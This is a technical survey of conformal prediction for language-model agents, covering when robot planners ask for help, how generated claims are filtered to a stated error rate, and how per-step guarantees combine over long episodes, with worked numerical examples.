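Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to three options at some step. An agent calibrated for single decisions takes the first option. An agent calibrated for 10 steps asks for help, because a probability of 0.04 is now enough to put the second option in the prediction set. With calibration for 40 steps, the set includes all three. A longer plan therefore leads to more requests for help because it has more steps and because the agent is more likely to ask at each one, even when the model's probabilities are the same.

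The guarantee doesn't need the independence assumption, which only simplifies the arithmetic. Calibration uses the worst score observed in each task, so if difficult steps cluster in the same tasks, the threshold can be less strict. In the extreme case where a task that causes one miss causes a miss at every step, longer plans don't need a stricter threshold. Splitting the error budget across steps in advance doesn't benefit from this clustering.

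Tasks of different lengths can share a threshold, but then the guarantee is an average over lengths. Suppose half the tasks take 5 steps and half take 40, with the same independent miss rate at every step. An overall miss rate of 10% then means misses in 2.4% of the short tasks and 17.6% of the long ones. A developer who cares about the long tasks should calibrate on them separately, provided the agent can tell at the start whether a task is short or long.

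### When several actions are acceptable

Many tasks have more than one correct plan. For example, three items can go onto their plates in six orders, and the acceptable actions at the second step depend on the choice at the first. Ren and colleagues treat the correct plans as branches of a tree. At each step, they keep the acceptable action in which the model has the highest confidence, given the actions already kept. This leaves one branch, which they score by its lowest-confidence step.

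If a prediction set contains any acceptable action, it also contains the highest-ranked acceptable one, whose confidence is at least as high. A robot that acts on a set with a single acceptable action therefore stays on the reference run's branch. Asking a person to choose can take the robot off that branch. Suppose the set contains "put the egg on the blue plate" at 0.5 and "put the carrot on the blue plate" at 0.3, and both are acceptable. If the person chooses the carrot, the answer is correct, but the egg is still on the table. The reference run would have moved the egg first and had the carrot left, so the guarantee no longer applies.

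To avoid this, the researchers list the options in order of confidence and ask the person to choose the highest-ranked acceptable one. Breaking this rule probably does little harm when the task is sorting food. The rule is harder to defend for an assistant whose owner cares about the order of things, because the owner has to follow the model's preferences when answering. The assistant also can't reword the options as a casual question, because that would hide the ranking.

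### Fifty trials with toy food

Ren and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that sorted toy food onto two plates, one for items a simulated person liked and one for items they disliked. Each trial used three of 28 items. The prompt gave the person's preferences for only ten of the 28, so predictions about the others were uncertain. A liking for celery, for example, suggests but doesn't guarantee a liking for carrots. The error target was 25%. As in the kitchen test, the researchers tuned the uncalibrated Simple Set baseline to the same planning error in simulation.

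| Planner | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Never asks | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0 | 0 |

The plan success rate of 0.76 is close to the 0.75 target, but the standard error over 50 trials is about six percentage points, so the closeness is partly luck. The more informative comparison is with the planner that never asks, which succeeded about half as often.

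KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. If the three steps in a trial were independent, the share of trials with a request for help would be almost the same, since 1 − 0.42³ is 0.93. By the same calculation, almost every 10-step episode would include a request for help. The robot asked about 1.7 questions per trial to place three items, and it still failed in a quarter of trials. If the person answered one question in twenty wrongly, the 75% guarantee would fall to about 66%.

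Execution errors mattered much less than in the kitchen. The arm failed to pick up or place an item only once in KnowNo's 50 trials, which accounts for the difference between 0.76 and 0.74. The researchers had put clear tape on items such as the donut and the waffle so that the suction gripper would hold. Physical errors also accumulate over a plan, and sequence-level calibration does not reduce them. An arm that successfully carries out 86% of its actions, like the one in the kitchen, would complete ten in a row only 22% of the time if its failures were independent.

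### Teams of robots

The proof for one robot applies unchanged to a team, because the team's decisions can be ordered into one sequence. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) present S-ATLAS, a planner in which robots choose their actions in turn. At each time step, the first robot's language model receives the mission and the history and scores a fixed list of actions. The second robot's model receives the same text plus the first robot's choice, and so on through the team. Three robots working for nine time steps make 27 decisions, and the plan's score is one minus the lowest confidence in a correct action among all 27.

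When robots choose actions in turn, each decision covers only one robot's options. With 28 possible actions each, two robots have 784 joint actions and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. In tests with two robots and a 90% success target, S-ATLAS with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, asked for help in 8% of decisions, while a planner that scored joint actions asked in 30%. S-ATLAS makes two decisions for each joint decision, so its equivalent rate is at most 16%, still far below 30%.

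KnowNo's approach of having a model write a few options also worked badly for teams of robots. When GPT-3.5 wrote four joint actions, at least one was valid at 95% of planning steps for a single robot, but at only 48% for three robots and 20% for ten. Asking for up to ten options barely helped. Even at the single-robot rate of 95%, more than half of 15-step plans would have at least one step with no valid option, if these failures were independent.

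The main test used 110 household missions in a simulator, such as delivering food to the sink and the table while one robot keeps away from a knife. GPT-3.5's plans were correct in 94.59% of missions at a 90% target and 96.57% at a 95% target. At the 90% and 95% targets, GPT-3.5 needed help with 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions, Llama 3 8B with 8.9% and 15.6%, and Llama 2 7B with 25% and 40%.

The 90% target was not very demanding, though. In a separate comparison on the same missions, Wang and colleagues removed the option of asking for help, and GPT-3.5 still got about 88% of the plans right. The low help rates are also per decision. At a rate of 4.4%, about 70% of missions with 27 decisions would include at least one request for help if requests were independent.

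Each test mission used 30 new calibration sequences. A developer who calibrated once with 30 sequences at the 90% target could be 99% sure only that coverage was at least about 75%.

When a robot's prediction set contains several actions, S-ATLAS can also have the team choose again in a different order, and it asks a person for help only after a fixed number of attempts. One reordering produced single-action sets in two of five missions where a robot's set had contained several actions. Wang and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee because the calibration sequences can also use varying orders. That seems wrong, because calibration uses whatever order is drawn, while the team keeps drawing orders until it gets single-action sets. Suppose that any order has a 10% chance of producing a set with only a wrong action and otherwise produces two actions, one of them right. Allowing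 one retry raises the chance of ending with the wrong action from 10% to 19%. The main test allowed no retries, so its success rates neither support nor refute the claim.

### Fine-tuning for fewer requests

CoFineLLM, the fine-tuning method that Wang and colleagues later developed, also calibrates with the worst-step score. In its tests, a simulated robot on a six-by-six grid had to find objects, pick them up or put them next to each other. The robot chose among six basic actions, such as "turn left" and "go forward". The researchers used 4,000 missions for training and 400 each for calibration and evaluation.

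CoFineLLM's help rate counts steps, but an owner may care more about the share of missions the robot completes without asking for help. At a 95% target, the training penalty on rival actions raised that share from 41.2% to 49.8%, so a robot that asks at about one step in ten still asks at least once in about half of its missions. The share rose from 76.3% to 92.2% at an 85% target, but only from 37.8% to 38.3% at a 96% target.

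Success was well above the target in every case. The fine-tuned planner completed 98.7% of missions at the 95% target and 97% at the 85% target. Without ties between scores, coverage with 400 calibration missions should exceed the target by no more than a quarter of a percentage point on average, which is too little to explain these gaps. The model may give many actions nearly identical confidence, or a miss in a grid world may seldom ruin the mission, because a robot that turns the wrong way can turn back. Either way, the success rate is a poor check on the prediction sets' coverage.

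Wang and colleagues also tested the planner without recalibrating it in a new environment, a three-by-five grid with traffic cones, hydrants and cars. At the 95% target, it succeeded in 98.1% of 80 missions and asked for help at 6% of steps. This is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a new environment. The smaller grid probably also shortened the plans, leaving fewer chances of a miss.

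### Deciding when to stop exploring

A robot answering a question about an unfamiliar house, such as whether the washing machine is on, must decide when it has seen enough. *Explore until Confident* (2024) uses a vision-language model both to mark promising places on a map and to answer the question. The model's raw confidence can make the robot stop too early or explore for too long, so the method uses conformal prediction to calibrate when the robot stops. In simulation and on a real robot, the method did better than baselines that explored without the model's guidance or left its confidence uncalibrated.

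Each new view is another chance for the robot to become certain of a wrong answer, so a threshold calibrated on single views would be too loose. Calibrating on the worst view of each exploration solves this. If the right answer stays in the prediction set at every view, then it is the one left whenever only one answer remains. A mistake can also affect fewer later steps than it could in a plan, because the episode ends when the robot stops. However, the robot's route must not depend on the threshold, or the calibration runs would contain different views from those the robot sees when deployed.

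*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of exploration to robots that help each other. Each robot tells its partner about objects that may be near what the partner is looking for, and a calibrated filter removes doubtful messages. In 70 simulated homes, two robots with three questions each took 445 seconds on average, compared with 594 seconds for robots that explored systematically without communicating. Without the filter, communicating robots did little better than robots exploring independently.

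The filter is useful, but it doesn't give an error rate for the team's episode, because Zhang and colleagues calibrate single messages and let the user set the confidence at which a robot accepts an answer. The message thresholds are also much stricter than standard conformal prediction would make them. They are the 60th and 82nd percentiles of the calibration confidences, and only messages above them are sent, so about 40% and 18% of comparable cases would pass. A conformal set with a 95% target has to keep about 95% of the correct ones.

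### How long the tested plans were

KnowNo's physical test had three steps per trial. CoFineLLM's missions appear to have had about six to eight steps, based on the share of steps with a help request and the share of missions without one. This estimate assumes that requests were independent, and the missions would be longer if requests clustered. S-ATLAS had the longest sequences, though much of their length came from adding robots.

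| Robots | Missions | Maximum time steps | Maximum decisions | GPT-3.5's success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 15 | 15 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 55 | 9 | 27 | 83.3% |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 40 | 95% |
| 15 | 8 | 4 | 60 | 87.5% |

Sixty decisions by 15 robots are not comparable to 60 steps by one agent. The largest teams had ten objects to move, so about a third of the robots had nothing to do, and "remain idle" should be an easy choice for them. The 60 decisions also spanned only four time steps, so an early error had little time to grow. The longest test for a single robot allowed 15 steps, and successful plans used 12 on average. The success rates of 94.59% and 96.57% are averages over all 110 missions, half of which had three robots, so the rate could be lower in the 27 missions with the most time steps.

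## Filtering generated claims to a stated error rate

A planner chooses from a short list of actions, so a program can score every option. Agents also write free text, such as contract summaries or search reports, and there are too many possible texts to list. Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality method avoids this problem by deleting doubtful statements from an answer the model has already written, and its guarantee covers the statements that remain.

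### From a full answer to a shorter one

The method calibrates on a set of prompts, each with the model's answer and a reference, such as a Wikipedia page or a contract.

1. A language model splits each answer into claims.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a confidence score. The one that worked best for Mohri and Hashimoto has the model answer the same prompt five more times and counts how many of the new answers support the claim.
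3. A person checks every claim against the reference. The program then finds the answer's own threshold, which is the lowest cut-off with only supported claims above it.
4. The developer sorts these thresholds and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new answer, the program deletes every claim that scores at or below that threshold, and a language model joins the rest into prose.

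An answer's own threshold is the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, or zero if the answer has no unsupported claims. Here are three invented calibration answers, each about a different office contract.

| Answer | Claim | Confidence | Supported by the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | The contract runs for two years | 0.90 | yes |
| Cleaning | Either side can cancel with 30 days' notice | 0.60 | yes |
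| Cleaning | The price is fixed | 0.40 | no |
| Catering | Lunch arrives at noon | 0.80 | yes |
| Catering | The price covers 60 meals a day | 0.70 | no |
| Catering | There is a vegan option | 0.50 | yes |
| Printers | The lease covers four printers | 0.95 | yes |
| Printers | Repairs are free | 0.30 | yes |

The three calibration answers have individual thresholds of 0.40, 0.70 and 0. With a 25% error target, (3+1) × 0.75 = 3, so the calibrated threshold is the third smallest, 0.70. If a new answer has claims at 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55, the filter deletes the claim at 0.55. The same threshold would leave one claim in each calibration answer, deleting both unsupported claims but also three of the six supported ones. A 50% target would lower the threshold to 0.40, which would keep six of the eight claims, including the false one about 60 meals.

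With probability at least 1−α, the reference supports every claim left in a new answer. By the rank argument, the new answer's own threshold is at or below the calibrated one with at least that probability, and when it is, the filter deletes every unsupported claim. Each answer, with its prompt and reference, counts as one case, and this guarantee is marginal.

Under this standard, an answer with twenty claims fails if even one is unsupported, while an empty answer always passes. Some filters use a looser standard. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, is designed to bound the expected share of unsupported claims among those it keeps. A 5% bound would allow every 20-claim answer to contain one unsupported claim. The share can also rise when the filter deletes a supported claim, so the loss isn't monotone and the basic rule for conformal risk control doesn't apply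 without a correction.

The final step, where the language model turns the list of claims back into prose, is a weak point. Mohri and Hashimoto instruct the model not to add or remove claims and assume that it does neither. A developer can avoid relying on this assumption by showing the list alongside the prose, as they suggest, or by passing only the list to the agent's next step.

### What the filter achieved with GPT-4

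Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method in the winter of 2023–24 on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They took 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore (short biographies), NaturalQuestions (questions typed into Google) and MATH (competition problems). They checked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier work by crowd-workers.

| Dataset | Answers with no unsupported claim, before | After filtering | Claims kept |
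|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 30% | 80% | about half |
| NaturalQuestions | 78% | 93% | about three quarters |
| MATH | 75% | 95% | most (about 90% for a 15-point gain) |

These figures are of little use for judging current models, whose unfiltered answers have different error rates. But they show that the confidence scores could separate many true claims from false ones. In one MATH problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and evaluated one of them wrongly. The filter deleted that evaluation, leaving a correct partial solution and one power for the user to work out.

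Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half 1,000 times. Factuality averaged close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about nine percentage points. With 25 calibration answers and a 20% error target, a developer could be 99% sure only that at least about 60% of filtered answers would be free of unsupported claims.

### Topics the model knows less well

Language models make more mistakes about obscure people than famous ones, and a single threshold doesn't correct for the difference. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and grouped the people by how many views their pages had received in one month. With the standard filter, the error rate was much higher for people with less-viewed pages, who are probably rarer in the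 training data. An agent that researches little-known suppliers could therefore have a far higher error rate than the stated one.

The method lets the threshold vary with the prompt. It fits a formula for the threshold to the calibration answers, with a term for each group. At a 10% error target, the fit penalizes a threshold that is too low for an answer nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. If the formula has only one constant term, the best fit is the ordinary 90% quantile. With terms for groups, the method reaches the target within every group, even when a prompt belongs to several at once, such as a medical topic and a data source. The fit also includes the new case, with trial values in place of its unknown score, which serves the same purpose as the n+1 in the basic rule.

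In the biography test, coverage was then accurate for both popular and obscure people, with the filter keeping more claims about the popular ones. However, the standard was looser than before. It allowed up to three false claims per answer, because the confidence scores were too weakly related to the truth for a stricter guarantee to leave much text. The least-viewed group also made up only 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration biographies.

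Cherian and colleagues' other changes keep more of the text. They tested these changes on medical questions, with 2,354 answers for calibration and 500 for testing in each of 100 splits. With a 10% error target and the repeated-answer score, the filter kept 24% of the claims on average. A score that combined four confidence measures, with weights learned on separate data, raised this to 39%.

They also let the target level vary from answer to answer, so that the program kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers and stated how reliable each answer was. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an answer that the standard filter deleted almost entirely at the 90% level. The new method kept nearly all of it at a 63% level. The stated levels varied between 50% and 85%, and in tests they matched how often the answers were free of unsupported claims. This is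 more useful to a person who can weigh a 63% answer than to an agent that passes only the text to its next step. To benefit, the agent has to pass on the level with the answer and use it when deciding what to do.

### Arguments with missing premises

Removing one line from a proof may make the rest impossible to follow, whereas a biography still makes sense without the date of birth. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with points on a straight line. The model works out the slope in two ways, sets the two expressions equal and solves for an unknown, but later makes an arithmetic mistake. The standard filter removes the mistake, but it also removes the second expression for the slope, which was correct. It keeps the line that sets "these" equal, so the reader can't follow the argument even though every remaining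 claim is true.

Coherent factuality is a stricter standard. It requires every claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and agreed background knowledge, so order matters as well as content. If a sequence meets the standard, so does any opening part of it. The filter can therefore stop before the first unsupported step and still return a sound partial argument.

To calibrate for this standard, the method uses GPT-4o to draw a graph of which claims each claim depends on. The filter considers only sets of claims that contain all the premises of their members. These sets are ordered from cautious to complete, and conformal calibration determines where to stop. On problems from MATH and FELM, a dataset for testing factuality, the method reached 90% coherent factuality and kept at least 80% of the claims. Calibration that ignored the graph didn't meet the target under the stricter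 standard.

The graph is also a source of error, because if GPT-4o leaves out a dependency, the filter can delete a premise that a later claim needs. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that the graphs were good enough in practice, but they couldn't enforce this. Their definition also accepts a logically sound answer that has nothing to do with the question. They considered this harmless because the models they tested always attempted a relevant answer.

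### Choosing whole answers instead of cutting them

Deleting text can't add a missing argument or replace a poor answer with a better one. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) leave each answer intact and calibrate which answers the system may give. In their experiments, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote 20 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o rated how likely each claim was to be correct if all earlier claims were, and the program multiplied each answer's ratings together. The system then picks at random from the answers whose product is at least a threshold τ, with a fixed weight on declining to answer.

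That weight, β, was 0.1. If a share s of the 20 answers passes, the probability of declining is

β / (β + (1−β)s).

The system declines 10% of the time when all 20 answers pass, 31% when five pass, 69% when one passes, and always when none passes. A stricter threshold therefore makes it decline more often on difficult prompts, while easy prompts still get full answers.

For each prompt and each value of τ, calibration computes the chance that the system would give an answer with a false claim. This chance can rise as τ gets stricter, because a correct answer may drop out before a false one. The researchers therefore use conformal risk control with the worst-case correction for non-monotone losses. The resulting bound holds on average for a system that draws 20 answers and selects from them in the same way. For a system that samples differently, it holds only in the limit of many calibration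 answers per prompt.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared the method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. Both methods met their targets. On MATH, the filter produced incomplete solutions at very high rates once the target reached about 60%. The new method lost completeness more slowly, and when it answered, its solutions became more complete as the target rose.

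The results for biographies were less clear. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated the new method's answers above the filter's when the new method didn't refuse, but it rated the filter higher overall because it rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. When the new method gave an answer, that answer was also slightly less likely than the filter's to be entirely correct. Both systems can still meet the same target because a refusal counts as correct.

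The method needs far more labels than a simple filter. With 450 calibration problems and 20 answers to each, 9,000 solutions have to be checked. The researchers used GPT-5.4 for this too, so the guarantee depends on how accurately it judged them.

### Rewriting the rejected steps

A system can also try again when it rejects a claim. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, check each step of a scientific solution as the model writes it. Rule-based checks test for violations of physical laws, such as energy conservation, and other checks compare the step with the earlier text and any picture. If a step fails, the model writes another one, starting from the steps that passed. The program builds a dependency graph as it goes and applies conformal calibration to it, much as in coherent factuality.

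On PhyX, a set of physics problems with pictures, Mo and colleagues report 50.1% correct answers and 91.7% scientific validity, compared with 45.8% and 76.8% for GPT-4 alone. The system made an average of 2.16 attempts per problem and took 53 seconds.

These numbers are weak evidence for the full method. A version without the dependency graph did better on both measures, with 53.1% correct answers and 92.1% validity. The full system's accuracy on MATH is 48.9% in one table and 47.9% in another. The researchers say they built the system on ByteDance's Doubao model, so the comparison with GPT-4 may partly reflect a difference between the models.

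Regeneration also changes what the developer has to calibrate. Suppose that 60% of a model's first attempts at a step are correct, and that a checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. If the system deletes whatever the checker rejects, 8% of cases end with a wrong step in the answer and 38% end with no step at all. If it instead regenerates the step until an attempt passes, and the attempts are independent, every case ends with a step and 12.9% of these steps are wrong. If the developer calibrated the threshold for deletion, the error rate after regeneration would therefore be higher than the stated rate. The calibration runs must include the whole regeneration loop, with the same checker, the same cut-off for rejecting a step and the same limit on attempts.

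As a simple form of self-correction, Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered argument back to the model and asked it to complete the solution, which further improved factuality. But the completed solution contains new claims, and the guarantee for the filtered argument doesn't cover them.

### Retrieved documents and faulty checkers

Many agents search for documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents supply facts for the model's answer, and the scoring function can check each claim against them. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filtering in this setting with open models from four families. They assumed that the search always returns a document containing the answer or enough information to deduce it.

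Documents improved the unfiltered answers across datasets and model sizes. They also made it possible to score claims with small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. These models matched or beat larger language models with less than a hundredth of the computation, which is a practical advantage for an agent that may need to check thousands of claims a day.

The guarantee was less robust, failing when the calibration data didn't match the questions in use and when the researchers introduced distractors. The theorem doesn't cover such mismatches, but an agent's questions often change from one task to the next. Keeping a threshold valid through those changes is a separate problem.

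Chen and colleagues also found that high targets produced many empty or useless answers. They therefore report the share of answers that still contain text and the factuality of those answers alone. Empty answers count as factual, so if half of all answers are empty and overall factuality is 90%, only 80% of the answers with text are free of unsupported claims. Among original answers with enough correct information to answer the question, they also measure how many still have enough after filtering. An owner can use this number to judge whether the assistant still works with the filter.

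Some questions need facts from several documents, as when one document names a person and another gives that person's employer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test of filtering on 60 such questions, with targets of 90% and 95% and 100 random splits. Sixty questions are too few to show much about the 95% target. If half of them are used for calibration, the threshold for that target is the highest of 30 scores, and all 100 splits reuse the same 60 questions.

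The quality of the labels may be a bigger problem than the size of the test. Human checking is expensive, so most recent work uses a language model to decide which claims the reference supports. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), which studies answers that several models produce together, used a second model and human annotators to check GPT-4o's labels on biographies. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on most claims but missed about one in three unsupported claims. Calibration counts the missed claims as supported, so true factuality may be lower than reported.

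If each failed answer contains one unsupported claim and the labeller misses a third of these claims at random, then when 10% of filtered answers fail according to the labels, 15% actually fail. The gap could be larger, because the misses are unlikely to be random. Plausible false claims can get high confidence scores from one language model and "supported" labels from another, and the filter then keeps the claims that the labeller gets wrong.

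If the labeller instead marks a true, high-scoring claim as false, the threshold for that answer goes up, and enough such mistakes raise the calibrated threshold. The filter then deletes more text than it needs to, but its output doesn't become less reliable. A developer should have a person check a sample of the claims that the labeller marked as supported, especially those with high confidence scores, because undetected errors among them weaken the guarantee.

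### When the next step relies on the answer

A person who reads a filtered answer can notice a gap and look for more information, but an agent may use the answer as a premise and act on it. Suppose an assistant reads a filtered summary of the catering contract, compares the price with a competitor's and sends a notice of cancellation. If the summary misstates the number of meals, the comparison may be wrong even if every later step is sound. The guarantee applies only to the summary, not to the decision to cancel.

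The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time. Suppose an episode uses ten filtered answers, each of which contains a false claim in 10% of episodes. Those errors could all fall in different episodes, and then every episode would have one false premise. The agent also writes its later questions after reading earlier answers, and calibrating on questions that people typed doesn't establish exchangeability with questions written partway through a task.

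Deletion can cause harm even when every remaining statement is true. Suppose the agent that frees up disk space asks a language model about an old folder and gets three claims, with these invented scores:

- the folder takes up 40 GB (0.95);
- nobody has opened it since 2023 (0.90);
- it may hold the only copy of the tax records (0.35).

With a threshold of 0.70, the filter works as designed and removes the warning. The agent then reads two true statements, both of which favour deleting the folder, and deletes it. A warning is often an inference from incomplete evidence, so it may appear in only one of several repeated answers and get a low score even when it is right.

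One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples shows a mild form of this. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and added a note that more information was needed to identify the one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, with his dates of birth and death. A reader looking for the politician would find nothing false in it, but would not learn that the name was ambiguous.

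Cherian and colleagues extend their method from false claims to other losses, such as toxic content, on two conditions: an empty answer has zero loss, and deleting a claim never increases the loss. Harm from a missing warning violates both. An empty report on a folder may lead the agent to delete the folder, and removing a warning from a report makes the report more dangerous. So a developer can't keep the same guarantee by simply redefining the loss as "the agent does something harmful after reading the answer".

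The newer methods can also remove warnings. Coherent factuality keeps the premises of each retained claim, but a warning is usually not a premise of any other claim, so the filter can delete it without breaking the argument. Posterior sampling keeps answers whole but can favour those without warnings. For example, if an answer's score is the product of its claims' ratings, three claims rated 0.95 each give a score of 0.86. Adding a warning rated 0.50 lowers the score to 0.43, so with a threshold of 0.60 the system would accept the answer without the warning and reject the one with it.

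A developer can exempt warnings from deletion and pass them on in a separate list, marked as unverified. The guarantee then applies only to the main list, and the agent needs a rule for handling warnings, such as asking a person before it takes any action that a warning concerns. The rule has to be limited to warnings because a filter that keeps 39% of claims deletes something from almost every answer, and an agent that asked about each deletion would hardly ever act alone. To measure how often the filter deletes true warnings, the developer can use the calibration data, in which a person has already checked every claim, by marking which of the true claims are warnings and counting how many of them the filter would have deleted.

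## Combining separate step guarantees over an episode

Different teams or companies often build and calibrate the parts of an agent separately. One part might choose which folders to delete, and another might filter a summary of their contents. Sequence-level calibration, which scores each plan by its worst step, requires scores from all the parts on the same calibration runs. A developer who buys the parts may get only a stated error rate for each. The developer can use those rates to bound the chance of an error somewhere in the episode, but only loosely.

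### From 1% to 50%

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 1% chance of an error at each. The chance of at least one error in the episode can then be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

To see why, take 10,000 episodes, so that each step goes wrong in 100 of them. If all 50 steps go wrong in the same 100 episodes, 1% of episodes contain an error. The share can't be lower, because the first step alone spoils 100 episodes. If each step goes wrong in a different 100 episodes, 5,000 episodes contain an error, or 50%. The share can't be higher, because there are only 5,000 errors in total. With pₖ for the error rate at step k,

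max(p₁, …, p_T) ≤ P(at least one error) ≤ p₁ + … + p_T.

The chance of at least one error in an episode is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. This limit, called the union bound, holds however the errors depend on each other. If 50 steps each have a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, a developer can promise only that the chance of any error is at most 50%. If the errors were independent and each rate were exactly 1%, that chance would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, but separate guarantees don't make the errors independent. With 100 such steps, the union bound reaches 100% and is useless.

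The average number of errors per episode is 0.5 in all of these cases, whether the errors spoil a few episodes or many.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) tested a pipeline of three language-processing stages, which found names in news text, linked them to database entries and sorted them by type. Each stage had its own threshold, set to target 90% coverage. If every stage covered exactly 90%, joint coverage could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and it would be 72.9% if the stages' errors were independent. Measured joint coverage was 86.5%. All the failures occurred in the 20% of sentences where the first stage was least confident, and joint coverage there was only 30%. Dividing a single 10% error budget equally among the stages raised joint coverage to 93.4%.

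However, the scores in this preprint measure the model's confidence in its own top answer, whereas a conformal score should use the correct answer. The test therefore shows how separate thresholds combine, but not how often the pipeline was right.

### Guarantees that assume a clean start

A tighter bound is available if each step has a survival-conditional guarantee, which limits its error rate in episodes where all earlier steps were correct. Of 10,000 episodes, at most 1% go wrong at the first step, so at least 9,900 remain. At most 1% of those go wrong at the second step, which leaves at least 9,801. After 50 steps, at least 60.5% of the episodes are still free of errors. If αₖ is the conditional error limit at step k, then

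P(no error) ≥ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_T).

This bound matches the result for independent steps, 39.5% in the example, but doesn't require the steps to be independent. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves both bounds for any chain of calibrated decisions and notes that the guarantee from ordinary split conformal prediction is sufficient only for the union bound.

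The reason is that ordinary calibration averages over every case at a step, including those where an earlier step has already gone wrong. In the worst case above, each step fails in a different 100 of the 10,000 episodes, so every step has a 1% error rate and all 50 ordinary guarantees hold. But only 5,100 episodes reach the last step without an earlier error, and that step fails in 100 of them. Its error rate on those episodes is 1.96%, nearly twice the stated rate.

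A developer could calibrate each step using only runs with no earlier error, but Lin and colleagues point out that the number of such runs shrinks geometrically with the length of the episode. If 5% of the remaining error-free runs go wrong at each step, only about 32 of 400 runs are left for calibrating step 50. The developer also needs separate data for the earlier thresholds, because those thresholds determine which runs count as error-free.

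Justifying the product bound gains little over the union bound when the error target is strict. If a 5% error budget is split equally over 200 steps, the product bound is 4.88%, compared with 5% for the union bound.

### What a split budget costs

The union bound guarantees an episode error rate of at most 5% if the step error rates sum to at most 5%. Over 200 steps, an equal split allows 0.025% per step. Since n calibration cases can't support a target below 1/(n+1), each step rule needs at least 1/0.00025 − 1 = 3,999 calibration cases.

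Even 3,999 calibration cases give only a marginal guarantee, and Li stresses that adding up marginal guarantees gives another marginal one. To have 99% confidence in the thresholds actually in use, the developer can also split the remaining 1% across the steps. The table gives the smallest calibration sets for a 5% episode target.

| Steps | Error allowed per step | Cases per step rule, marginal | Cases per step rule, 99% confidence for all steps together |
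|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 199 | 1,379 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 999 | 8,513 |
| 200 | 0.025% | 3,999 | 39,609 |

If the cases come from complete runs, 3,999 runs of 200 steps contain 799,800 steps to label. Labelling them at 12 seconds per step, the pace of KnowNo's multi-step labelling, would take about 2,700 hours. Calibrating on the worst step of each run instead requires at least 19 runs for the same 5% target.

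If all 200 steps use the same threshold, the developer can calibrate it with fewer labels by picking one step at random from each run and labeling only that step. This bounds the average error rate over the steps, which is enough for the union bound because the sum of the error rates is 200 times the average. The number of labels falls to 3,999, but the developer still needs 3,999 runs.

Splitting the 5% unequally lowers the number of cases some steps need but raises it for others. A step that gets 2 of the 5 percentage points needs only 49 cases, but the other 199 steps then need 6,633 each.

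### What counts as a correct step

Even exact error rates for every step don't determine how often the episode succeeds. In the two-step coin example from Lin and colleagues, multiplying the step rates predicts success in a quarter of episodes, but the true rate is a half if both steps need heads and zero if they need opposite faces. For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their successes,

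P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The two coin cases are ρ = 1 and ρ = −1.

The impossible case depends on how one labels a step. Lin and colleagues use local labels, which mark a step correct if it achieves its own goal. Suppose an agent has to move old files to a backup drive and then save today's work there. The move succeeds but fills the drive, so the save will fail. With local labels, the first step is correct and the second is wrong.

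One could instead mark a step correct only if the task can still succeed afterwards. The move then counts as the error because it left no way to finish. In the coin example, if the two steps need opposite faces, the first step would never be correct, so a confidence of one half would no longer be calibrated. With these labels, an episode succeeds exactly when every step is correct, so a bound on step errors also bounds failed episodes.

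But such a label can't be determined from the step alone, because it depends on whether some successful continuation exists. Estimating that is about as hard as predicting the outcome of the episode. Local labels are easier to collect, but the task can still fail when every step is labeled correct.

### Errors in episodes of up to 50 steps

Lin and colleagues measured this gap in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. They gave two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, up to 50 steps per episode. The simulator includes an expert planner that works out the remaining plan from any state. The researchers labelled a step wrong if it made that plan longer.

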